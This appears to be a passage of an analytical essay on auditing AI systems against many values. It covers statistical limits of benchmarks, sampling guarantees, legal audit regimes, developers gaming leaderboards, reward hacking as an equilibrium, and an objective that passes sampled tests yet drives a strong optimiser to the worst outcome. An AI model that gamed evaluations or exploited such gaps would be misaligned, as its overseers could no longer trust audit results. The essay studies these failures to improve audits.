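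Values can conflict without being incommensurable. In the earlier example, teaching and entertainment conflict because more of one means less of the other, but the families have a precise rate of exchange between them. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, use theorems about fairness to support a pluralist view of values. These theorems prove that, outside special cases, no model can satisfy several conflicting definitions of fairness at once, but they leave open whether people could agree on a rate of exchange between the definitions. Dai and Xiao also cite the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that fundamental human values are plural, that they sometimes cannot be reconciled, and that this does not make any of them less valid.

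The school's choice of a tutor doesn't show that it already had a weight for friendship, even if choosing implies one. The same head teacher might choose differently next year without having made a mistake either time. Whether or not the weight existed beforehand, an auditor can report the weight at which the verdict changes. "Llama wins if Character counts for more than 9%" is useful to a reader who has a weight in mind, and to one who is confident only that it should be well above or below 9%. A reader who rejects weights altogether needs thresholds or the profile instead.

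### The case for one number

In 2001 the economist Michael Jensen argued that companies should have a single objective, the long-run value of the firm. A manager who has to maximise profits, market share, staff welfare and environmental performance cannot do so when they conflict, and has no rule for choosing between them. In Jensen's view she in effect has no objective. She is also hard to hold to account, because she can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever measure it improved. Jensen objected to scorecards with many measures because they give managers no overall score.

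The argument applies to AI companies. A tutoring company with fourteen separate grades can advertise its best three, and if its grade for independence falls, it can say it prioritized wellbeing this year. A published formula for combining the grades prevents this. It also lets parents dispute the weight on independence, whereas they may never learn how a head teacher weighed the separate grades in private.

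But a manager judged by a single number is accountable only for what that number measures. Facebook's rule that no change should materially reduce "meaningful social interactions" was clear, and managers followed it to the detriment of accuracy and civility. Jensen could answer that Facebook needed a better single objective rather than several. If human values are as complex as Yudkowsky argues, however, that objective would have to include most of the long list, with relative weights that nobody has agreed on.

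Jensen's argument also doesn't show that the scores must be added together, because the manager needs only a rule that decides between options, and a sum is one of several that would. A school could rule out any tutor that falls below set minimums for honesty, safety, independence and wellbeing, then choose the one that raises unaided test marks the most. This gives the company one thing to maximise and several limits to respect, and anyone can check afterwards whether it did both. The school would still need to decide in advance what to do if no tutor meets the minimums.

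### The case for keeping them apart

Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, argue that nobody can meaningfully average different harms, because their importance depends on the use. Their example is photo-captioning software. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it gives them useful social context, while transgender and non-binary people may object to a machine guessing it. If one test rewards correct guesses and another rewards not guessing, neither group can tell from the average score whether the software suits them. No change can improve both scores at once, so a rule that allowed only Pareto improvements, which raise one score without lowering the other, would block every change.

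Wang and colleagues recommend a suite of separate tests, with experts and affected people deliberating openly about the results for a particular use. They accept a specialised leaderboard when its makers understand the application well and state which values they put first. Otherwise they would avoid leaderboards, because people tend to trust a ranking despite its caveats.

Displaying the scores separately can mislead too. Wang and colleagues warn about radar plots, which draw each score along a spoke and join the ends into a shape. The order of the spokes strongly affects the shape, so a reader who judges by its area unknowingly combines the scores by an arbitrary rule. A table avoids this problem, but a long one is tiring to read. Deliberation also leaves room for the evasion that worried Jensen, unless the group records its reasons and the school publishes them.

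Dai and Xiao go further and argue that conflict between metrics is useful. Different groups understand fairness differently, so deleting a metric to make the rest consistent removes some group's view from the evaluation. They consider the objection that conflicting metrics will confuse users and regulators, and reply that a regulator can require each metric to be satisfied within a stated tolerance. They cite a study of 18 real datasets by Bell and colleagues, which found many models that nearly satisfied several incompatible definitions of fairness. Even when a theorem rules out perfect scores on every metric, many models may therefore still score acceptably on all of them. Someone still has to choose the tolerances, which act as thresholds.

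Dai and Xiao's other main claim, that training on conflicting goals makes models more robust, is less relevant to an audit. In one of their examples, adding a privacy requirement to a medical imaging model made it 2% worse on its own hospital's data and 5% better on data from another hospital. This suggests that a second goal can stop a model from relying on quirks of its training data. But their training formula is a weighted sum of the goals, so the developer has already chosen how much of one value to trade for another. An audit that keeps the scores apart lets other people see the results of that choice.

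Supporters of separate scores have not yet worked out some practical details. In *More checks make AI fairer*, Schwarz (2024) reports that Wang and Russakovsky are still studying how many tests a suite needs, how to present the results and who should evaluate them.

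## How many values an audit can check

On a fixed budget, each value an auditor adds leaves less evidence for the others. ImpactBench has 48,540 conversations, but only six for each model on each of its 809 criteria.

The standard error of a pass rate is roughly the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one. For a true rate p and n conversations, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true rate of 50% and six conversations, the standard error is about 20 percentage points. With six conversations each, two models that both truly pass half the time will score at least 33 points apart on about 39% of criteria.

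Cutting the error to 5 points would take 100 conversations per criterion, or 809,000 for the ten models. For a fixed total number of conversations, the error on each value grows with the square root of the number of values, so covering four times as many values doubles it.

Six conversations are also too few to find a rare harm. If a tutor encourages self-harm in 1% of the conversations where the subject comes up, an auditor who reads six of them has a 6% chance of seeing it. The auditor would need to read 299 to have a 95% chance.

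### False alarms

A longer list also produces more false alarms. Suppose the auditor tests whether the tutor falls short on each value, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. If the tutor falls short on none of 20 values and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it falls short on none of 809 values, she should expect about 40 false alarms.

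Tests that share data are not independent, which changes the chance of at least one false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) considers an evaluator who compares four equally good models in all six possible pairs. A model that has a lucky run looks better than all three of the others at once, so the results of the comparisons are related. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%, but in a simulation it was about 19%.

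The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 values, the auditor raises an alarm only if a result that bad would occur by chance at most 0.25% of the time. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but she will miss more real problems. Suppose she has 100 assessments for each value, the standard is a 50% pass rate, and the tutor's true rate on one value is 38%. She would detect the shortfall about two-thirds of the time without the correction, but only about a quarter of the time with it.

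The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and allows some false alarms, but limits their expected share of all alarms, usually to 5%. The auditor computes a p-value for each test, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing is wrong, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 tests, she compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. She finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that result and all those before it. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses this procedure because it runs many tests of whether each model's preferences are coherent.

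The choice of correction for multiple comparisons matters less than the amount of data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, in simulations with pass/fail scores, tests detected the best option an average of 21% of the time with Bonferroni and 26% with Benjamini–Hochberg.

Grouping related criteria reduces the number of tests and gives each one more data. ImpactBench's 14 subareas average 58 criteria each, or about 347 conversations per model. If the conversations are independent, the standard error for a subarea of that size is 2.7 points or less. But a group average can hide a serious failure. A model that goes from always passing one of 58 criteria to always failing it loses only 1.7 points from the group's average.

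An auditor can partly avoid this with a hierarchical test, which checks the groups of criteria first and then the individual criteria within any group that seems to have a problem. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in how chatbots respond to different users, recommends such tests for future work. It corrected for the many words it tested within each comparison, but not for the number of domains, models and metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive only.

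Severe harms need their own tests because neither a group average nor six conversations will reliably reveal them. ImpactBench uses 4,854 conversations per model. With the same number, an auditor could run 300 on each of ten severe harms and still have about two for each of the other 799 criteria, which she would report only as group averages. She could also screen all the criteria quickly and then run 100 new conversations on each of the 40 with the worst results. The second round has to use new conversations because some of those 40 will have done badly by chance.

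### Sampling the requirements

An auditor who can't check every requirement thoroughly could check a random sample, as a pollster interviews a sample of voters. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate how large the sample has to be. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard theory of when a system's success on examples it has seen extends to new ones. They use it to study when success on the sampled requirements extends to the rest.

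Each requirement has three parts:

- A loss, which scores the system's behaviour from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). For the tutor, the loss could be 1 if it writes a pupil's answer for her and 0 if it does not.
- A distribution of situations in which to measure the loss, such as conversations with pupils whose homework is due the next morning.
- A threshold, the highest average loss that is acceptable, say 0.1.

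Giving each requirement its own situations and threshold prevents good results in common situations from hiding bad ones in rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Its average score can improve because it predicts ordinary driving better, even if it becomes worse at avoiding rare hazards. With a separate requirement for hazards, better predictions of ordinary driving can't make up for failures to avoid them.

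The audit then works as follows:

1. Someone defines a population of requirements and how likely the auditor is to draw each one.
2. The developer receives some of these requirements, trains the model on them and stops changing it.
3. The auditor draws new requirements from the same population. These are held-out requirements, which the developer has not seen.
4. She tests the model in new situations for each one. If its average loss exceeds the threshold, she squares the excess, and otherwise she records zero.
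5. She does the same for a random selection of the training requirements, using new situations.
6. She subtracts the average for the training requirements from the average for the held-out ones. The result estimates the "mis-alignment gap".

A large positive gap means the model's success on its training requirements overstates how well it meets the others. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, because a model that does equally badly on both has no gap.

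### What the guarantee costs

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a sufficient number of tests. To estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the auditor draws N new requirements and k situations for each:

N = ⌈8 ln(4/δ)/ε²⌉ and k = ⌈1/ε⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10. She also makes 3,506 draws from the training requirements, again with ten situations each, so she needs 70,120 test situations in all. That is more than ImpactBench used for ten models, and the number of new requirements is over four times the number of criteria in the benchmark.

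Both numbers are needed because the estimate has two sources of error. The sample of requirements may be unrepresentative, which a larger N corrects. Squaring only the excess also makes the estimate for each requirement slightly too high on average, because bad luck adds to the score and good luck does not cancel it. Only a larger k corrects this second error.

An error of 0.1 can also hide large violations, because it applies to squared violations. A tutor that met all its training requirements but exceeded every other threshold by 30 percentage points would have a gap of 0.09. The audit could not reliably distinguish this tutor from one with no gap. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 70 million test situations.

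Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore propose a second estimator, which tests most requirements on very few situations and a small number of them on more situations to correct the bias. The number of test situations then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. But the constants in their proof are large. At an error of 0.1, the improved method needs about 4 million situations, and it needs fewer than the simple method only for errors below about 0.0015. The constants are probably larger than necessary, so a practical version might need fewer situations.

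They also offer a test that takes much less work for an auditor who needs only a pass-or-fail verdict. The auditor samples some of the requirements and accepts the model only if it passes every one in the sample. The table shows how much work each method takes at 95% confidence.

| Method | What it establishes | New requirements | Test situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple estimator | The gap, to within 0.1 | 3,506 | 70,120 |
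| Improved estimator | The gap, to within 0.1 | About 1 million | About 4 million |
| Pass every requirement | At most 10% of requirements have a violation of more than 10 points | 60 | 2,100 |

If more than 10% of requirements have violations that large, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60. But the test also rejects many good models. Suppose the tutor is allowed to write a pupil's answer in up to 10% of conversations, every other requirement has the same limit, and the tutor's true failure rate is 5% on each. With 35 situations per requirement, it would pass all 60 only about once in 400 attempts. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would nearly always pass.

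### Where the requirements come from

These guarantees assume that the auditor can draw requirements at random from a known population, and nobody has such a population for a tutor. An auditor who drew at random from ImpactBench's criteria would pick one from KORA, the benchmark of risks to children, 16% of the time and one about environmental information less than 1% of the time, which would give the criteria weights that nobody chose. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recognise that a set of requirements may contain many near-duplicates and still leave out important ones.

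They suggest that an AI system could generate requirements from a description of what people want, and could look for missing ones by examining a model's failures. This would make it practical to produce thousands of requirements. But the generator may share the tested model's blind spots, and generating more requirements with it would not reveal them.

Random sampling also gives severe requirements no extra weight. A severe requirement that makes up 0.1% of the population has only a 6% chance of appearing among 60 draws. Even if it appears among 3,506 draws, failing it barely changes the average. An auditor should therefore always test the most severe harms directly and use random sampling for the rest.

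### An objective that passes every sampled test

Theorem 5.1 of Cross and colleagues seems to contradict the guarantee. They represent each possible state of the world as a point in a bounded space. People's values, f, and the agent's objective, g, are continuous functions on that space, ranging from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The objective passes the test if, for a state sampled from a given distribution, the probability that f and g differ by more than α is below β. According to the theorem, for any α and β above zero, however small, some objective passes the test yet leads a strong enough optimiser to the state that people value least.

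The main idea of the proof is to add a thin spike to people's own values at the worst state, so that the agent ranks that state highest. The spike can be thin enough for the resulting objective to pass any such test. If the spike covers one state in a million, an auditor who checks 70,120 random states has a 93% chance of missing it. Testing the worst state doesn't help much, because another objective could have its spike right beside that state.

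The two theorems are compatible because they concern different situations. Aligned-PAC's guarantee covers a fixed model's average behaviour in the situations the auditor samples. Theorem 5.1 concerns the situations an optimiser reaches, which the sample may almost never include.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the difference with an example in which a model can give three replies to a prompt.

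| Reply | How often the model gives it | How acceptable it is | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The model gives A or B in 98% of cases, and the reward ranks those two correctly. An auditor who sampled ordinary replies would correctly find an average acceptability of 0.74. If the developer then generates five replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84, because A usually wins. With 100 replies, the average falls to 0.47, because C is usually among them.

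An audit therefore applies only to the amount of optimisation the system had when the auditor tested it, because an objective that is harmless in a weak system can be harmful in a stronger one. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would rarely get a change accepted, let alone cause serious damage. Testing the random agent would reveal almost nothing about what a very capable one would do with the same objective.

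Cross and colleagues expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned, but they do not calculate how likely a disastrous one is.

### When developers train on the audit

So far the auditor's sample and the developer's choices have been separate. But if a school buys whichever tutor gets the best audit result, companies will start to improve whatever the audit measures.

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills so that they can teach what the tests cover.

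In the main version of their model, the worker's costs depend only on the total attention she gives to all her tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder it is to measure those other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when a good measure of one task exists.

A school could apply this by paying the tutoring company a flat fee and using the audit only to decide whether to renew the contract. A flat fee works best if the company will do a decent job without a bonus, which is not certain. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks that are easy to measure from tasks that are hard to measure. The school could use an AI system for vocabulary and arithmetic practice, judge it by test results, and leave essays to a teacher.

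*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same model to AI. A fraction λ of the system's behaviour follows its evaluation, and the rest follows what people want. Suppose people care equally about four values, the evaluation covers two of them at the correct weights, and λ is 0.6. The two omitted values then get 40% of the weight they should have. If quality on each value grows with the square root of effort, each omitted value gets about 7% of the effort instead of 25%.

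Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations will cover a shrinking share of what matters as systems use more tools, because every pair of tools can interact. If each tool and half the pairs need checking, and an auditor can run only as many checks as there are tools, she could cover at most 31% of what needs checking with ten tools and 9% with 40. However, this counts every interaction equally, and many may matter very little. An auditor who checked the most dangerous ones first could cover most of the risk with a small share of the checks.

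### When people adopt the score as their goal

A published audit can also change what its readers care about. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how this happens when someone has rich or still-forming values, encounters a simplified version of them, and lets that version dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own situation. One example is the law school rankings published by a US magazine, which the sociologists Espeland and Sauder studied. Many schools gave up distinct missions, such as legal research or serving poor communities, because a lower rank meant fewer students and donations. The schools were responding to incentives, but the rankings also changed what most prospective students wanted. These students came to want the highest-ranked school, where they might once have thought about what kind of lawyer they hoped to become.

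Warnings beside a score may not prevent this. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, people largely ignored the report, and governments worked hard to raise their rank even though no concrete reward depended on it. A head teacher who chose an AI tutor to make pupils more curious might likewise end up judging the tutor by its audit grade.

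Nguyen doesn't object to using a simple measure under control. His example is someone who counts her daily steps to become healthier and stops every few months to ask whether she feels better. A school could similarly ask teachers each year whether the tutors with good audits are the ones that help their pupils. This check protects against people adopting the grade as their goal in place of their own values. Keeping the audit questions secret can't prevent that, because people can pursue a grade even if nobody knows which questions produced it.

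### Evidence that developers game tests

Some developers take advantage of how a test works. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this practice and found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A company with a weaker family of models could overtake a company that had a stronger family but submitted only once.

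A developer can gain in this way even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by luck. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimated the gain from 4,676 Arena matches. Choosing the best score among 27 versions, the number of private Llama 4 variants on the Arena, would add about 45 points. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a model with a true lead of 45 points over another would win 56% of their matches.

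But it is unclear how much gaming affects AI benchmarks as a whole. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for and ten that they had not. It found no statistically significant sign that developers had trained for particular benchmarks or reported scores selectively. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed moderate gaming. Most of the benchmarks also tested ability, so one way for a model to score better was to become more capable. On a test of warmth or respect for autonomy, it may be easier for a model to learn the right phrases than to treat people well.

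### Hidden and rotating criteria

An auditor can make gaming harder by publishing the full list of values she might check but not which ones she will check. In the example with four values, suppose the developer knows that the audit will cover two but not which two. Each value is then equally likely to be checked, so the developer's best strategy is to give each a quarter of the effort. The auditor checks no more than before, but the developer now has a reason to attend to every value on the list, though not to values left off it.

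If the auditor tells the company which requirements its tutor failed, those requirements are no longer secret. The company can fix those failures and nothing else, so she has to draw new requirements for the next audit. A pool the size of ImpactBench's would last for 13 audits of 60 requirements. Changing the requirements also makes one year's scores harder to compare with the next year's, as Gloo found when it revised its benchmark. Keeping a small set fixed while rotating the rest would make comparison easier, though developers would learn the fixed set.

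Limiting the number of attempts matters as much as hiding the questions. Suppose a tutor that should fail has a 5% chance of passing the test of 60 requirements. A company that submitted 27 such tutors, each tested on a new sample, would have a 75% chance of getting at least one through. The auditor should therefore count every attempt and publish the number, or require stronger evidence after each failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantees also assume that the developer fixed the model before the audit and did not use the results to choose it.

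### Thresholds instead of maximisation

If the school asks only that a tutor meet a minimum on each value, a company gains nothing from raising an audited score above that minimum. It then has less reason to push any one measure to the extreme, where measures tend to stop tracking the goals they stand for. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training method in which the developer repeatedly retrains the model with more weight on the requirements it is furthest from meeting, then uses a random mixture of the resulting models. The method is guaranteed to work if some model can meet every requirement with room to spare and training reliably finds good models, but only for the requirements the developer trained on.

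Thresholds can be gamed in their own way. Thomas and Uminsky report that when the English health service set targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures, 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had. An auditor can similarly check a company's figures by asking pupils directly.

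A minimum also gives a company no reason to do better once it has passed. This is acceptable for honesty if the minimum is high, but less so for learning, where a school wants as much as it can get. The company may still meet every minimum and then maximise something else, such as its return rate, which leaves any value without a minimum as exposed as before.

### Weaker optimisation

Quantilizers address the danger in Theorem 5.1 more directly. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the replies a model gives before anyone optimises it. It ranks the actions by the objective and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

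In the three-reply example, a quantilizer that uses the top half gives reply A 96% of the time and reply C 4%, for an average acceptability of 0.88. The original model scores 0.74, and always choosing the highest reward scores 0.40. The choice of q matters a lot, because a quantilizer that uses the top 2% would always give C and also score 0.40.

Suppose an auditor samples from the same base distribution as a quantilizer and establishes that the objective is badly wrong about at most 0.1% of actions. If the quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% of actions, it will choose one of the bad ones at most 1% of the time. Without this limit on optimisation, the auditor's result would not guarantee that. Even so, at 1% per decision, the chance of at least one bad choice in 100 independent decisions is 63%, which is too high if one mistake could be disastrous.

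Thomas and Uminsky note that a quantilizer gives up some utility and depends on knowing a safe base distribution. If the original replies already discourage pupils from working alone, picking from the top half of them won't fix that. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly concludes that reducing optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward, and that developers need to improve the reward as well.

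A company could apply the same idea to its own decisions. It could pick at random from the tenth of tutor versions with the highest return rates, or stop testing new versions once the rate was good enough. It would get fewer returning pupils than a competitor that maximised the rate, so it would probably need an outside reason to hold back, such as a contract that depends on the audit.

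## What audits under current laws and standards examine

A law can give a company a reason to protect a value that its main metric leaves out, but only if the law covers that value and someone checks compliance. New York City's law on hiring software prescribes a formula for measuring the one value it covers, while the European Union's law on large online platforms covers many values without prescribing any formulas.

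### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City to get a yearly bias audit of certain software that screens applicants for jobs or promotion. The audit covers equal treatment by sex, race and ethnicity. Its metric is the impact ratio, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines for software that selects applicants:

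impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software advances 300 of the men and 200 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio would reach 0.8 if the software advanced 240 women instead of 200. It would also reach 0.8 if the software advanced 250 men instead of 300, even though no more women would move forward.

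The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks good candidates. Software that chose at random from a large pool would have ratios close to 1 but be useless to the employer. The ratio doesn't account for differences between the groups either, which can make it misleading outside hiring. In the study of the health-care algorithm that predicted cost, Black patients were about 12% of the patients but 17.7% of those it automatically selected for extra care. The impact ratio would have been 1 for Black patients and about 0.65 for White patients. An auditor who relied on the ratio would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged White patients, although Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores.

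When hiring software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. For example, if half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

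Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the city's own example of a scoring tool, the ratio for women is 0.82, which looks acceptable, but the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Splitting the data this way can leave groups so small that one person's score changes the ratio substantially. Only three of the 12 Asian women in the example scored above the median, and if one more had, their ratio would have been 0.44. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection or scoring rate.

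The auditor must not have helped build or use the software, and during the audit must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer then publishes a summary on its website and tells applicants that it uses the software. It can face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for breaking these rules, but not for a low impact ratio. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the result. Other laws may still apply. In December 2025, New York State expressly recognised claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, whether or not the employer intended it.

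### What employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so outsiders can't tell a missing audit from an unnecessary one, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

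Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The paper puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case that relied on a published audit could cost much more.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had reported that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, which is compatible because it counted individual ratios rather than audits. About 4% of its 386 ratios were not above 0.8, and since these ratios came from only 13 reports, that is roughly one per report. Employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them.

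Missing data make even the good ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose hiring software advances 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.8, but another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If all 500 were women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 240/1,500, or 16%, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case for each group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

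Some audits contained almost no evidence about hiring. Employers may use test data when they have too few real applicants, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or nothing about its own applicants. One auditor gave its clients' software a "passed" verdict, sometimes without demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a client.

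### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

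Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had received few complaints. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about the software if they don't know it exists. The city's technology office could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the department did not consult it when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

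The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert, reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Better enforcement would make audits more common and more accurate, but they would still measure only the impact ratio.

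The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a broader study of how algorithmic tools affect hiring and daily work, but only in city government. The city must publish a single report that includes feedback from employees.

According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, relies on telling applicants about the software, though courts may take an employer's bias testing into account. New York City requires a measurement but doesn't prohibit a bad result, so combining its requirement with Illinois's prohibition would make a stronger law than either.

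### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a much longer list. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess four groups of "systemic risks" every year:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
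- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing.

*Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes a decision-tree method for these assessments, points out that the second group refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter includes rights to education, health care and family life, so the law covers much of the lists that philosophers have proposed. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find.

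Under Article 37, each platform pays an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes the arrangement as two layers, in which the platform assesses its own risks and the auditor checks its compliance. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can use the auditors' findings in enforcement.

The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under Article 37, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), any opinion other than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations, or to justify doing something else. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the law, but a negative opinion does not trigger a fine by itself.

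Published audit results vary widely with how they are counted. Compact (2026), a Dutch periodical, reports that in 2024 every audited platform except Wikipedia received some negative conclusions. In the 2025 cycle, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one. But the audit firm KPMG (2026) reports that 6% of opinions were negative in the second year, down from 11% in the first.

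The likely explanation is that KPMG counted opinions on individual obligations, while a platform that fails even one obligation gets a negative overall opinion, and nearly all platforms do. If an auditor checked 50 obligations and each had an independent 6% chance of failure, only about 5% of platforms would pass them all. The results for individual obligations are more informative. For example, the report on the Play app store that Google (2025) published grades each applicable provision on a four-step scale from "in compliance" to "not in compliance".

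### Whether auditors check effects

The audits have been least critical where the law's values are broadest. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) examined the first cycle of opinions on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections, mental health and children's rights. Nearly every platform had failed some part of its audit, but most opinions on these two articles were positive or positive with comments. Only X received any negative ones, and auditors declined to give an opinion on four platforms that the Commission was investigating.

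This pattern is less surprising given that the auditors checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a measure against it, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that platforms had defined some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. The European Commission expects this in its rules on audits, and an auditor who has remarks about a platform's benchmarks can still give the opinion "positive with comments".

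An auditor who checked only that a documented risk was linked to a countermeasure could have missed a problem with Facebook's old ranking. She would have found internal reports on divisive content and a ranking penalty for harmful posts. But the penalty often failed, and she would have had to look at which posts reached the top of people's feeds to discover that.

Auditors lack a good way to measure most of these effects. *Click, Branch, Audit* notes that methods for assessing systemic risks are missing. A positive opinion requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which an auditor can reach about whether a document exists but can hardly reach about a platform's effect on a national election, because there is no comparison group.

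That defence is weaker for effects that researchers have already measured. Outsiders measured how X's feed affected warmth between political opponents, and a platform can run such experiments far more cheaply on its own users, with their consent. An auditor could treat a risk assessment as incomplete if the platform had the means to measure an effect and chose not to. This would still check procedure, but it would produce evidence about outcomes.

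### The AI Act's impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

1. how the organisation will use the system
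2. for how long and how often it will do so
3. which groups of people the use is likely to affect
4. what specific harms those people risk
5. how humans will oversee the system
6. what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

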